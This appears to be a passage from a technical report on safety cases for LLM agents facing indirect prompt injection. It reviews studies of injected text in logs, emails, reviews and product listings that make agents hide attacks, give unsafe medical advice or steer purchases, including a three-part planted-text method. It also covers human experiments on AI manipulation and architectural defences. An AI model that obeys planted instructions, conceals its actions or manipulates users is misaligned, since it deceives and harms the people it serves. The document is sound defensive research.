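Pandey and Bhujang used two main metrics. The suppression rate is the share of malicious entries that the model labels benign. The injection success rate also counts summaries that accept the injected instruction or omit the attack, and recommendations to do nothing or not to escalate the incident.

| Defence | Classification, persona hijack: labelled benign | Summary, context manipulation: labelled benign | Summary, context manipulation: injection success | Recommendation, context manipulation: injection success |
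|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 68% | 0% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured | 15% | 0% | 75% | 37% |
| Sanitised | 22% | 0% | 27% | 8% |
| Constrained | 33% | 0% | 38% | 10% |

With the naive defence, context manipulation never produced an explicit "benign" label in a summary, but in 96% of cases the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitoring system that checked only for the label would have reported no successful attacks. Constrained outputs cut this rate to 38% by preventing the model from writing freely, but it could still choose a template that made the attack sound harmless.

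The label count may have missed even plain statements. The paper quotes a summary from a successful context manipulation attack that says the entry "has been classified as benign", yet it reports a suppression rate of zero for that type of attack on summaries under all four defences. The label check may have tested for a set format rather than the sentence's meaning.

A better test for summaries like these is whether someone who read only the summary would know that an attack happened. It catches omissions, soft wording and false verdicts, whatever words the model uses.

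The study didn't run the malicious entries without injections, so it isn't a full paired test. Some of the 96% could be bad summaries that the model would have written anyway, but probably not much of it. Obfuscated payloads had a 0% success rate on the same task, which suggests that the model rarely omitted an attack unless an injection worked.

GPT-4o-mini is old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would make the naive classifier label 92% of malicious entries benign, but the real figure was 0%. A safety case therefore needs measurements on the model it covers, repeated when the model changes.

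### Concealed attacks in a public competition

An attacker who changes what an agent does usually also wants to hide this from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested whether attackers could do both. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

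The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In each one, the participant controlled a piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judge scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 against written criteria. The criteria always included concealing the injection and the harmful action, and sometimes included giving the user a false explanation. An attack passed the second check if it scored above 7 on every criterion.

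In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Text hidden in someone else's review makes it post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review is up. Both attacks can succeed using only actions that a designer might reasonably permit.

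Participants made 8,648 successful attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those successful attempts also passed the check on the final response. The equivalent share for Opus 4.5 was 23.7%. A response could fail this check without warning the user, because some scenarios also required a false explanation. Still, the gap between the action and response results shows that a model's tendency to obey an injection and its tendency to hide the result need to be measured separately.

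Users often read only the agent's final response. The interface may also list the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect in practice. After a concealed attack, the user sees an ordinary summary of their inbox, and nothing in it suggests that they should check it. A tester who reads only that summary can't detect the missing deadline either, and has to compare the summary with a clean run or with the inbox itself.

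Khodayari and colleagues gave models web pages containing 100 real injections, asked for summaries, and checked by hand whether the model followed the injection and whether it told the user about it. Scoring both would help here, because an agent that gives a slanted answer with a warning has still failed, but the user has a chance to catch the mistake.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Most models also had their reasoning mode turned off, and the organisers asked vendors to disable extra filters. However, participants chose which attempts to submit, and only 67,634 went to the judges. Any successful attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure, which lowers the rates. Participants may also have missed stronger attacks.

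For in-permission harm, the bigger limitation is that only two of the 41 scenarios depended on the agent's response alone. The competition provides good evidence that attackers can conceal what an agent has done, but little evidence of how often they can change an answer when no tool call is involved.

### Medical advice with and without an injection

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran a paired test of models' answers. They simulated conversations between a patient and a model in 12 scenarios, including nausea in pregnancy and a severe cough. In the injected version, the patient's request for treatment included hidden instructions promoting an unsuitable remedy, such as thalidomide for the pregnant patient or the opioid oxycodone for the cough. Some of these instructions cited invented research.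 The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the injection and three times without it.

Researchers first tested three small models, then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models in October 2025, with five injected and five clean runs per leading model.

| Models | Knowledge cutoffs | Unsafe advice with injection | Unsafe advice without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
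| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | October 2023, June 2024, August 2023 | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2024, January 2025, January 2025 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

For the small models, the answer shift is 90.7 percentage points. The paper's breakdown by scenario includes only one unsafe answer in the clean runs, not four, but the shift is above 90 points with either count.

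The comparison with clean runs mattered more later in the conversation. Two turns after the main recommendation, the models gave unsuitable opioid advice in 18 of 36 injected conversations and mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 clean ones. The injection therefore raised the rate by about 22 percentage points, less than half of the 50% success rate in the injected conversations.

These results don't measure how often injections succeed against agents that read web pages or emails. The injection was in the patient's own message, as if a malicious browser extension had altered it on the way to the model, and a model may be more likely to follow instructions there than in text from a stranger. The sample for the leading models is also tiny, and five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate of only about 50%.

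*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) came closer to an agent's situation by planting the instructions in documents given to the model as reference material. It graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Two older models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each gave answers graded 2 or above in 59.4% of cases. But Qwen's answers were graded 3 or above in only 1.6% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Llama. A safety case based only on the first figure would treat the two models as equally dangerous.

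The size of that gap is uncertain. A larger Qwen model did the grading, and two other models tested as graders agreed with it on which answers were highly harmful in only 75% and 78.5% of cases. The researchers also counted unreadable grades as unsafe. Still, there is a strong case for grading severity as well as counting successful injections, particularly when a bad answer could be anything from a misleading citation to a dangerous dose.

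### What the test is for when the hijack is assumed

An assume-compromise argument starts from a successful hijack, so it does not treat a low measured success rate as a limit on harm. A low rate may only mean that the tester's attacks were weak. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that had succeeded on a few per cent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95.41%, with an average of 78.79% across the tested agents, after an automated attacker revised them using the agent's responses.

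The clean runs still provide the baseline for measuring the harm. If the assistant recommends the attacker's headphones in 12% of clean runs, a hijack can raise this to 100%, a shift of 88 points. This is now the relevant figure, rather than the 49 points measured with one particular injection. For a ranked list, the largest shift is from the item's usual place to the top, and for a score, it is from the usual score to the maximum.

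The injected runs show which false answers the output format permits. One run that produces a fake phone number in a summary is enough to establish that the format allows it. A false answer that never appears in testing may still be possible.

Testing the format directly is therefore better. The tester can write the most harmful answer that the attacker could want, substitute it for the model's output, and see whether the rest of the system delivers it to the user. Muruaga tests tool calls in an equivalent way, by inserting the attacker's call.

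For the security logs, the constrained format stops the model from inventing a phone number for staff to call, but it still lets the model choose a benign-sounding template for any entry. An attacker who controls the model can choose that template every time, so an assume-compromise argument has to use 100% as the rate of hidden attacks, not the measured 38%.

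## Measuring whether users act on the manipulated answer

If the shopping assistant recommends the €190 headphones and the user buys the €80 pair anyway, the attacker has gained nothing. Uptake measures how often the attack changes what users do, as the share who act on the manipulated answer minus the share who would have done the same without it.

When harm depends on how the user responds, such as by following advice or missing a payment, an estimate of expected harm needs to include the share of users who respond that way. When the agent places an order itself, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone, although some users will cancel the order or return the goods.

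### The clean baseline

Suppose 45 of 100 users buy the attacker's headphones after a manipulated answer, and 10 of 100 similar users buy them after a clean one. Uptake is the difference between the two rates, or 35 percentage points.

The comparison group should use the same assistant without the injection, rather than shop without help. ProMarket reports experimental evidence that people who rely on conversational AI for shopping advice tend to spend more, even when the products are no better. If the comparison group shopped unaided, a tester would blame the attacker for extra spending that the assistant causes even without an injection.

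A tester also has to measure uptake separately from the answer shift. If an injection changes the agent's answer in only 60 of 100 runs, a comparison of users' final actions includes 40 users who never saw a manipulated answer. The result already accounts for the failed injections, so multiplying it by the answer shift would count them twice. An assume-compromise argument assumes that every user sees a manipulated answer, so it has to use the figure for the users who did see one.

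### Following planted text to the user's decision

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a seller could get an agent to choose its product by planting text in the product's listing. The seller could not see the user's private notes, and could not change the agent's tools, the agent's permissions or the facts about any product, so any harm came from actions the agent was already permitted to take.

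The planted text had three parts:

- Target control told the agent to recommend the seller's product and keep it as the final choice.
- Private binding told the agent to read the user's notes and connect the user's needs to features that the product really had.
- Prospective support told the agent to offer follow-up help, such as a setup checklist, before asking for a decision.

The seller wrote the text in advance without knowing anything about the user, so it could use the same text on everyone. The text also included an instruction to the agent not to invent facts.

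The test covered 24 kinds of decision, including consumer, travel and software choices. Each came with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, making 144 task blocks per condition. The user always had three options. Depending on the difficulty, the seller's product was better than its rivals, comparable to them or worse, but it always met the user's basic requirements. In one of the hardest tasks, the seller's grocery membership cost $105.60 a year and had no saved shopping lists, while a rival with saved lists cost $92.16.

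Wang and colleagues ran these tasks in three simulated environments. In PARE, the agent can open the user's local notes. In TGL, a separate component first decides whether the agent should speak. In ProPerSim, the agent automatically receives relevant memories about the user. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models took turns simulating the user. The baseline was the same task with neutral text in the listing. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's product.

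| Environment | Chose the product, neutral text | Chose the product, planted text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

These are averages over the six simulated users, and the rate rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user. In ProPerSim, the agent recommended the seller's product in 73.5% of the attack runs, and the simulated users accepted about 80% of those recommendations. If an agent always made the recommendation, 80% would be a better estimate of the acceptance rate than 60.6%, though the agent may have recommended the product mostly where it was easier to accept.

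The results for worse products matter most to a safety case, because a user who ends up with the best product has lost little. With neutral text, no simulated user chose the worse product. With planted text, between 50.0% and 89.6% did so in PARE, depending on the model simulating the user. The range was 12.5% to 58.3% in TGL and 16.7% to 29.2% in ProPerSim.

When GPT-5 played both roles in PARE, the share of runs that ended without a choice fell from about 64% to 10%, which accounts for roughly 70% of the gain. Users who would otherwise have chosen nothing may lose most of the price they paid, rather than just the difference in value between two products.

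The gains also depend on how persuasive the clean assistant is. With neutral text in PARE, GPT-5 almost never connected the product to the user's notes, so the planted text made it more persuasive than usual. Five other assistants made this connection more often without an attack, and GPT-5, as the simulated user, chose the target in 33.8% of their clean runs on average. Planted text raised this to 61.7%, a gain of 27.9 points. A safety case for a different assistant shouldn't use the 77.4 figure.

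### Why the user's private context mattered most

Wang and colleagues tested each part of the planted text separately to find out which part caused the effect. These are the results with GPT-5 as both assistant and user.

| Planted text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Target control | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Target control and private binding | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
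| Target control and prospective support | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Adding private binding to target control raised the rate by 36.1 points in PARE, 16.7 in TGL and 4.9 in ProPerSim. The small gain in ProPerSim makes sense because the agent there already receives the user's memories. Offers of help raised the rate slightly when the recommendation included a personal reason and had no effect otherwise.

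One task shows how private binding works. The user needed an API gateway, software that controls access to an online service, and the user's notes mentioned that an earlier gateway had forced changes on the service's clients. With neutral text, the agent recommended a rival product and marked the seller's "Not recommended". With planted text, it recommended the seller's product because existing clients could keep using it unchanged. This was true and mattered to the user, who accepted the recommendation even though the product was more expensive and worse in other ways. The seller couldn't have written that pitch because it had never seen the notes.

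Wang and colleagues then checked whether personalised proposals succeeded only because they contained more detail. They took proposals from 43 PARE tasks in which the seller's product was comparable to its rivals, and showed them again to GPT-5, which played the user. GPT-5 accepted 55.8% of the proposals that used target control alone. Cutting these to about half their length lowered acceptance to 18.6%, while doubling their length raised it only to 60.5%. Proposals with correct private binding were shorter than the original target-control proposals, and GPT-5 accepted 90.7% of them.

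GPT-5 rejected every proposal with a fixed or mismatched configuration, regardless of length. Each simulated user had four specific requirements, so a wrong setting gave it a concrete reason to refuse, and longer proposals only made the poor fit clearer.

That result offers limited reassurance because the planted text told the agent to stay truthful. An attacker could instead have the agent claim that an unsuitable product meets all four requirements. The replay doesn't show how many users would notice that the claim was false.

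Private binding also wasn't the strongest addition for every assistant. With Gemini 3 Pro in PARE, it raised the rate from 58.3% to 62.5%, while prospective support raised it to 75.0%. An uptake test should still give the agent the private context it will have in real use, because testing an email assistant with an empty inbox could make its recommendations look much less persuasive than they will be.

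### Longer conversations

The main test allowed one proposal and one decision. In a second test, the simulated user could object, and the conversation could last up to five exchanges. Each of the 25 tasks involved a request that the user had good reasons to refuse, such as a request for unpaid work or a recurring commitment. In one, a software company wanted to publish a sentence from the user's private thank-you message as a testimonial.

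When GPT-5 played both assistant and user, planted text raised the rate of strict authorisation from 8% to 24%, or from two conversations to six. Strict authorisation means explicit approval of everything the attacker wanted. This was the largest increase among the five model pairings tested. Of the other four, one rose from 8% to 20%, one rose from 0% to 4%, one fell from 4% to 0%, and one stayed at 0%.

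The planted text affected the agent's first reply far more than the rest of the conversation. GPT-5's first reply recommended the attacker's goal in 92% of attack runs, compared with 8% of clean ones. After the user resisted, 31.3% of its next replies still supported the goal, compared with 20.8% in clean runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, 65% of the replies after resistance still supported the goal. In the testimonial task, when the user refused, Gemini suggested using only their first name, then gave way when they refused again. The example of planted text that Wang and colleagues print for this task told the agent to respect a repeated refusal, but a real attacker could leave out that instruction.

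The main limit of both tests is that every user was a language model. The models also responded differently to the same advice. In clean TGL runs, GPT-5 recommended the target at almost the same rate to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude chose it 1.4% of the time and Gemini 35.4%. The tests don't show which model, if either, behaves like a person. Wang and colleagues say their rates describe the benchmark and don't estimate how real users would behave.

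### Experiments with people

Experiments with human participants give better evidence of how people respond, but in the main ones the assistant got its manipulative aim from the developers' instructions, not from text planted by an attacker.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the agent was neutral. A second had the hidden aim of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

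In emotional decisions, 42.3% of choices moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the second agent, compared with 12.8% after the neutral one, a difference of 29.5 points. For financial decisions, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, a difference of about 33 points, but its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of about 27. The list of tactics did not significantly change these rates.

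Without the neutral agent as a baseline, a tester would estimate the financial effect at about 60 points, roughly twice its real size. These differences still only approximate uptake, because they include moves to harmful options other than the one the agent promoted. The choices were also hypothetical, so a participant who picked a bad fitness tracker lost nothing.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read one-sided information on cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these conversations, the model also had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could commit part of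 a small bonus to a donation, an investment or a supplement trial.

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. In finance, the share of participants who changed sides rose from 35.2% to 65.1%, which is less than double, but the odds ratio was 3.44. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The first two columns cover only participants who initially disagreed with the side they saw promoted.

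| Domain | Changed sides, cards | Changed sides, AI told to manipulate | Committed money, cards | Committed money, AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35.2% | 65.1% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Public policy | 31.5% | about 49% | 12.1% | 14.7% |
| Health | 46.3% | 55.1% | 9.7% | 11.0% |

In finance, the AI raised the share of people who changed sides by about 30 percentage points, but the share who committed money by only about 10. The money differences for public policy and health could be due to chance. A safety case that treated every changed opinion as an action would therefore overstate how often users act on the manipulated answer. The money measure is also inexact, because it counts participants who staked their bonus on a strategy the AI had argued against.

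The cards used for comparison were also slanted, so subtracting their effect measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It doesn't measure how much more a manipulative assistant sways users than a clean one does, which could be a larger effect. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were particularly persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's safety guardrails made it less engaging on health. An assume-compromise argument can't rely on those guardrails, so the small health effect is not a safe upper limit.

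*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured real choices by asking 2,012 frequent readers to pick an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or a chat assistant running one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. This baseline doesn't depend on any assistant being neutral.

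| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chat assistant's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Persuasion moved choices by about 41 points compared with chance. Hidden persuasion moved them by about 21 points compared with chance, or 14 points compared with putting the sponsored books first. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may therefore have to accept influencing fewer users.

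Participants had little at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, more than 60% of each group took the money. Sponsored books were no worse on average, because the researchers chose them at random. The experiment shows how easily an assistant can influence a choice the user hardly cares about, but not how many people would accept a clearly worse product. Among participants who had talked to a persuasive assistant, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned about the sponsorship, so telling people afterwards may undo little of the effect.

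### Whether the results apply to planted text

A user reading a recommendation can't tell whether the assistant's aim came from its developer or from a product review. An attacker who controls the assistant's wording could make it write anything the persuasive assistants wrote in these experiments. So if the hijack is complete, the human results are reasonable evidence of what the attacker could achieve with similar users and decisions.

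These studies are weaker evidence of what a particular piece of planted text would achieve. Sabour and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues found that giving the assistant only a hidden goal often worked about as well as also giving it tactics, so a short injection might be enough. But participants talked to the manipulative assistant for at least ten turns in the Sabour study and at least five in the Akbulut study. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, planted text lost much of its influence once the user objected.

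Planted text can change recommendations. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud describes a test of persuasive wording in product comparison articles. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases without any change to its specifications. Multiplying this 76% by the 61.2% for sponsored books would be a mistake, because the assistant in the eBook experiment actively argued for its choice, while a model that ranks a product first may describe it neutrally. When Salvi and colleagues put sponsored books first but did nothing else to promote them, they found little effect.

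Many attacks on an email assistant don't involve persuasion. A user who reads that the insurer has renewed the policy, for example, has no reason to object. Users could act on such answers far more often than they did in any of these experiments, none of which measured this.

A direct experiment would need:

- Human participants, randomly assigned to the same assistant with clean or injected content. A third group would use an assistant with the same aim in its developer's instructions, to show how closely the earlier human studies match an injection.
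- Realistic private context for the assistant, such as an inbox or a list of requirements, and a target that is worse for the participant by a known amount.
- Real but small stakes, with compensation for anyone who loses out.
- Separate records of what the assistant wrote and what the participant did. The main comparison should include everyone in each group, because dropping the runs in which the injection failed would leave two groups that no longer match.
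- A follow-up after a few days, because some people will cancel or return what they bought.

Detecting a smaller effect requires more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 290 people in each group. A rise from 10% to 13% needs about 1,800 in each group.

### Choosing an uptake figure

A worst-case argument should assume that the user acts on the manipulated answer. An estimate of expected harm across many users can assume that only a fraction of them do, preferably expressed as a range for each kind of action. The ranges below are starting points based on the human experiments.

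| What the user does | Closest evidence | Uptake in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a cheap product that the agent promotes | Salvi and colleagues | 14 to 41 |
| Changes a financial preference | Sabour and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues | 27 to 33 |
| Commits a small sum to an investment | Akbulut and colleagues | 8 to 10, or up to 30 if preferences turn into actions |
| Pays for a health product | Akbulut and colleagues | 0 to 4, with no reliable upper limit |
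| Relies on a false statement about a bill or deadline | None | Up to 100, less the clean rate |

The range should reflect differences between conditions as well as sampling error. For the sponsored books, the margin of error on the 61.2% rate is about 5 points either way, but telling the assistant to hide its aim lowered the rate by 20 points. Reporting only the margin of error makes the estimate look far more certain than the evidence allows.

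Higher stakes are a reason to widen the estimate's range, because people may check more carefully before spending €3,000 than before choosing a free book, and researchers can't ethically test this by causing large losses. The finance study found a gap between participants' opinions and what they did with their money, but they staked at most about a dollar, so the gap doesn't justify lowering the estimate further for larger sums.

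Responses to manipulation also vary between user groups. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money on health and public policy, even though fewer of them moved further towards a view they already held. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them, so their figures are weak evidence about users who may be especially vulnerable. A safety case for an assistant with such users should estimate their uptake separately, because averaging them with everyone else could hide most of the harm, and should use the top of the range until better data is available.

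## Limiting how much one source can change an answer

A safety case can't rely on users to ignore a manipulated answer, so it helps to design the system with an influence limit, which caps how much one untrusted source can change an answer. For example, a shopping assistant might let a single review slightly change a product's score, but never let it determine which product the assistant chooses.

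If a single model reads every source and writes the answer, an attacker who hijacks it through one source controls the whole answer. The designs below therefore split the work between several model calls. Whoever makes the safety case then assumes that the attacker controls every call that reads the attacker's text, and has to show that this text never reaches the other calls.

### Reading each source separately

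Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a product recommender in which a separate model call reads each review and reports only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary code then combines the reports and ranks the products. They call this the map-reduce pattern. A review that tells the model to recommend a rival product has no effect on that rival, because the call handles only that review. The attacker can still make the call return perfect marks for the reviewed product, but could get the same result by writing a very positive review.

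The combining code has to reject values outside the permitted range, or a hijacked call could return 500 on a five-point scale. It also has to give each review the same weight. If each call reports how relevant its own review is, and the code uses that as a weight, the attacker can make one review count for far more than the others.

Suppose a product has 50 reviews and each call returns a score from 1 to 5. A false score can differ from the score it replaces by at most 4, so it moves the mean by at most 4/50 = 0.08. The limit for *k* false scores is 4*k*/50, so five can move the mean by at most 0.4, and moving it by a full point takes at least 13.

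The same limit applies to the choice of product. If the code picks the product with the highest mean, and every product has 50 reviews, *k* false scores can't make it pick one whose honest mean is more than 4*k*/50 below the best, however the attacker divides them between raising one product's mean and lowering another's. The limit is much weaker for products with few reviews. With two reviews, one false score can move the mean by 2 points, so the code should require a minimum number of reviews.

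Attackers usually add reviews instead of altering existing ones. If they add *k* reviews to 50 honest ones, the mean moves by at most 4*k*/(50 + *k*). Attacking a rival often takes fewer reviews than promoting a product. Suppose the attacker's headphones average 4.0 and a rival pair averages 4.2, each over 50 reviews. The attacker needs 13 extra five-star reviews to overtake the rival, but only four one-star reviews to bring the rival below 4.0.

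### Mean or median

The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of reviews is even. It can resist a small group of fake reviews better than the mean, but this depends on the honest scores. The example in the table has 5 one-star, 5 two-star, 10 three-star, 20 four-star and 10 five-star honest reviews, so the honest median is 4. In each row, the attacker replaces the honest scores whose removal helps the attack most.

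| False scores among 50 | Most the mean can move on any set of reviews | Highest median the attacker can reach | Lowest median the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 5 | 2 |
| 26 | 2.08 | 5 | 1 |

An attacker who controls 26 of the 50 scores can set the median to any value, whatever the honest reviewers wrote, but would need all 50 to control the mean as freely.

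The median can also fail with far fewer false scores. If 26 honest reviewers gave one star and 24 gave five, the median is 1, but replacing two of the one-star scores with false fives raises it to 5. Replacing any two scores moves the mean by at most 0.16. Anyone writing a safety case can therefore state in advance the most that false scores can change the mean, but for the median they have to calculate that limit from the actual scores or assume that honest reviewers mostly agree.

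Both limits are numbers of false scores, and one person may be able to post many of them. The safety case therefore needs evidence on how many accounts an attacker could run and whether the shop checks that reviewers bought the product. Testing the model cannot provide this evidence, because it concerns the shop and its reviewers.

### CVs and emails

Averaging doesn't help with CVs, because each candidate's score depends on a single document, which the candidate wrote. A candidate who hijacks the model call that scores their CV can get full marks. Reading each CV in a separate call still protects the other candidates, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, because an instruction in one CV to ignore everyone who worked at a certain company affects only the call for that CV.

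When each candidate is scored separately, one false score can push any other candidate down by at most one place, and *k* false scores by at most *k* places. If 200 people apply for ten interviews and two of them hide text in their CVs, at most two honest candidates lose an interview. If a single model read all 200 CVs together, one applicant's hidden text could change the entire shortlist.

An assistant can process an inbox in a similar way, using a separate call to read each email and return whether it requests a payment, the amount and the deadline. The sender's address comes from the mail server, and ordinary code lists the results. An injected email can't make the assistant say that the insurer has renewed the policy, because the call that reads the insurer's request never receives the injected email. The attacker can still add a false bill to the list, or send hundreds of emails to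 bury the real bill.

The main drawback is that no call can compare sources. If the insurer later writes to cancel its request, the list shows the request and the cancellation as separate items. Fixed categories also leave out details that matter to a particular buyer, such as a reviewer's complaint that the headphones hurt when worn with glasses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users may not think of the right categories for a product they don't know, and suggest asking a model to propose some first. The model has to propose them before it reads any reviews.

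### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

Some agents have to decide what to do next based on untrusted text, so code can't do all the combining. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold a written instruction. The design also caps the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

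In one shopping agent, a quarantined agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. A privileged agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The researchers ran the agent on 500 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. They added an injection to one randomly chosen review of the product the agent was supposed to find. The injection claimed the product was a federally banned substance and told the agent to leave the page and buy something else. They ran each request five times with the attack and five times without it. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the right product in at least three clean runs, but in at least three injected runs visited that product's page and then chose another.

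They also tested an agent that arranges meetings by email and one that fixes software bugs.

| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

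The zeros are good evidence that injected instructions did not reach the privileged agent. They don't show that its decisions were sound, because an attacker can still make the quarantined agent return misleading values. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this. In the shopping test, only one review per product contained an injection, and one bad score usually has little effect on a median.

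The shopping agent experiment treated only the reviews as untrusted, but the privileged agent also reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description. On a real marketplace, the seller often writes the description, and the seller in the experiments by Wang and colleagues planted text there. A safety case for such an assistant would therefore require restricting the description as well.

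The calendar agent has a similar problem. It chooses a meeting time from fixed slots, but the quarantined agent writes the meeting's description and location as free text, which goes straight into the user's calendar. An attacker could put a false address or a harmful link there. The test would not have counted either as a successful attack, because it counted only cases where the agent leaked private calendar data.

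The shopping result probably understates the loss of usefulness. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. Its shopping requests specify attributes and a price, which an agent can mostly check without reading reviews, so the agent may have lost little when the reviews were replaced with numbers. The bug-fixing result is a better guide to tasks in which the wording matters. When the agent received a bug category, file numbers and line numbers instead of the bug report, its task completion rate fell by 23.3 percentage points.

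### Dual-model designs

The calendar agent handles free text with a method from the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then have the software show the variable's contents to the user or put them in an email.

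As with the email to John Doe, an injection can change the text but not the plan. Jacob and colleagues describe an email summariser built like this and say the user can safely read the result. The summary is safe in that it can't hijack the planner, but the attacker may have written all of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a draft reply could also carry instructions, or even new injections, to the user's coworkers.

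One remedy is to have trusted components write the sentence, leaving gaps only for the untrusted values. In an example from the same paper, the privileged model writes a template saying that a candidate is the best because they have a given number of years more experience than the others. Quarantined models extract each candidate's years of experience, and code does the subtraction. A candidate can lie about the number but can't change what the sentence is about. The template has to come from a component that never reads the attacker's text. In the security-log experiment, the model that read the injected logs also chose the template, and attacks on summaries still succeeded 38% of the time.

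Another remedy is to show original passages instead of a summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The model only selects which parts of the leaflet to highlight, so it can't invent a dose, though it can still leave out a warning. In their example, the leaflets are trustworthy and the user's question may contain the attack. In an inbox, the passages shown could come from the attacker's email, so the assistant would have to show which email each one came from.

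Templates and quotations both make the assistant less flexible. A template works only for the question its author expected, and a user who wanted a summary may not want to read passages from ten emails.

### Labels that follow untrusted data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and tracks the label as the data moves through a system. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. Anything a model writes after reading both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted. Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call.

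*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built on this principle. Its basic rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the agent decided on it without reading untrusted data. An ordinary agent can no longer meet this condition once it opens a stranger's email. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted results in variables, as a dual-model design does, but it hides them only when reading them would change the label on the planner's context.

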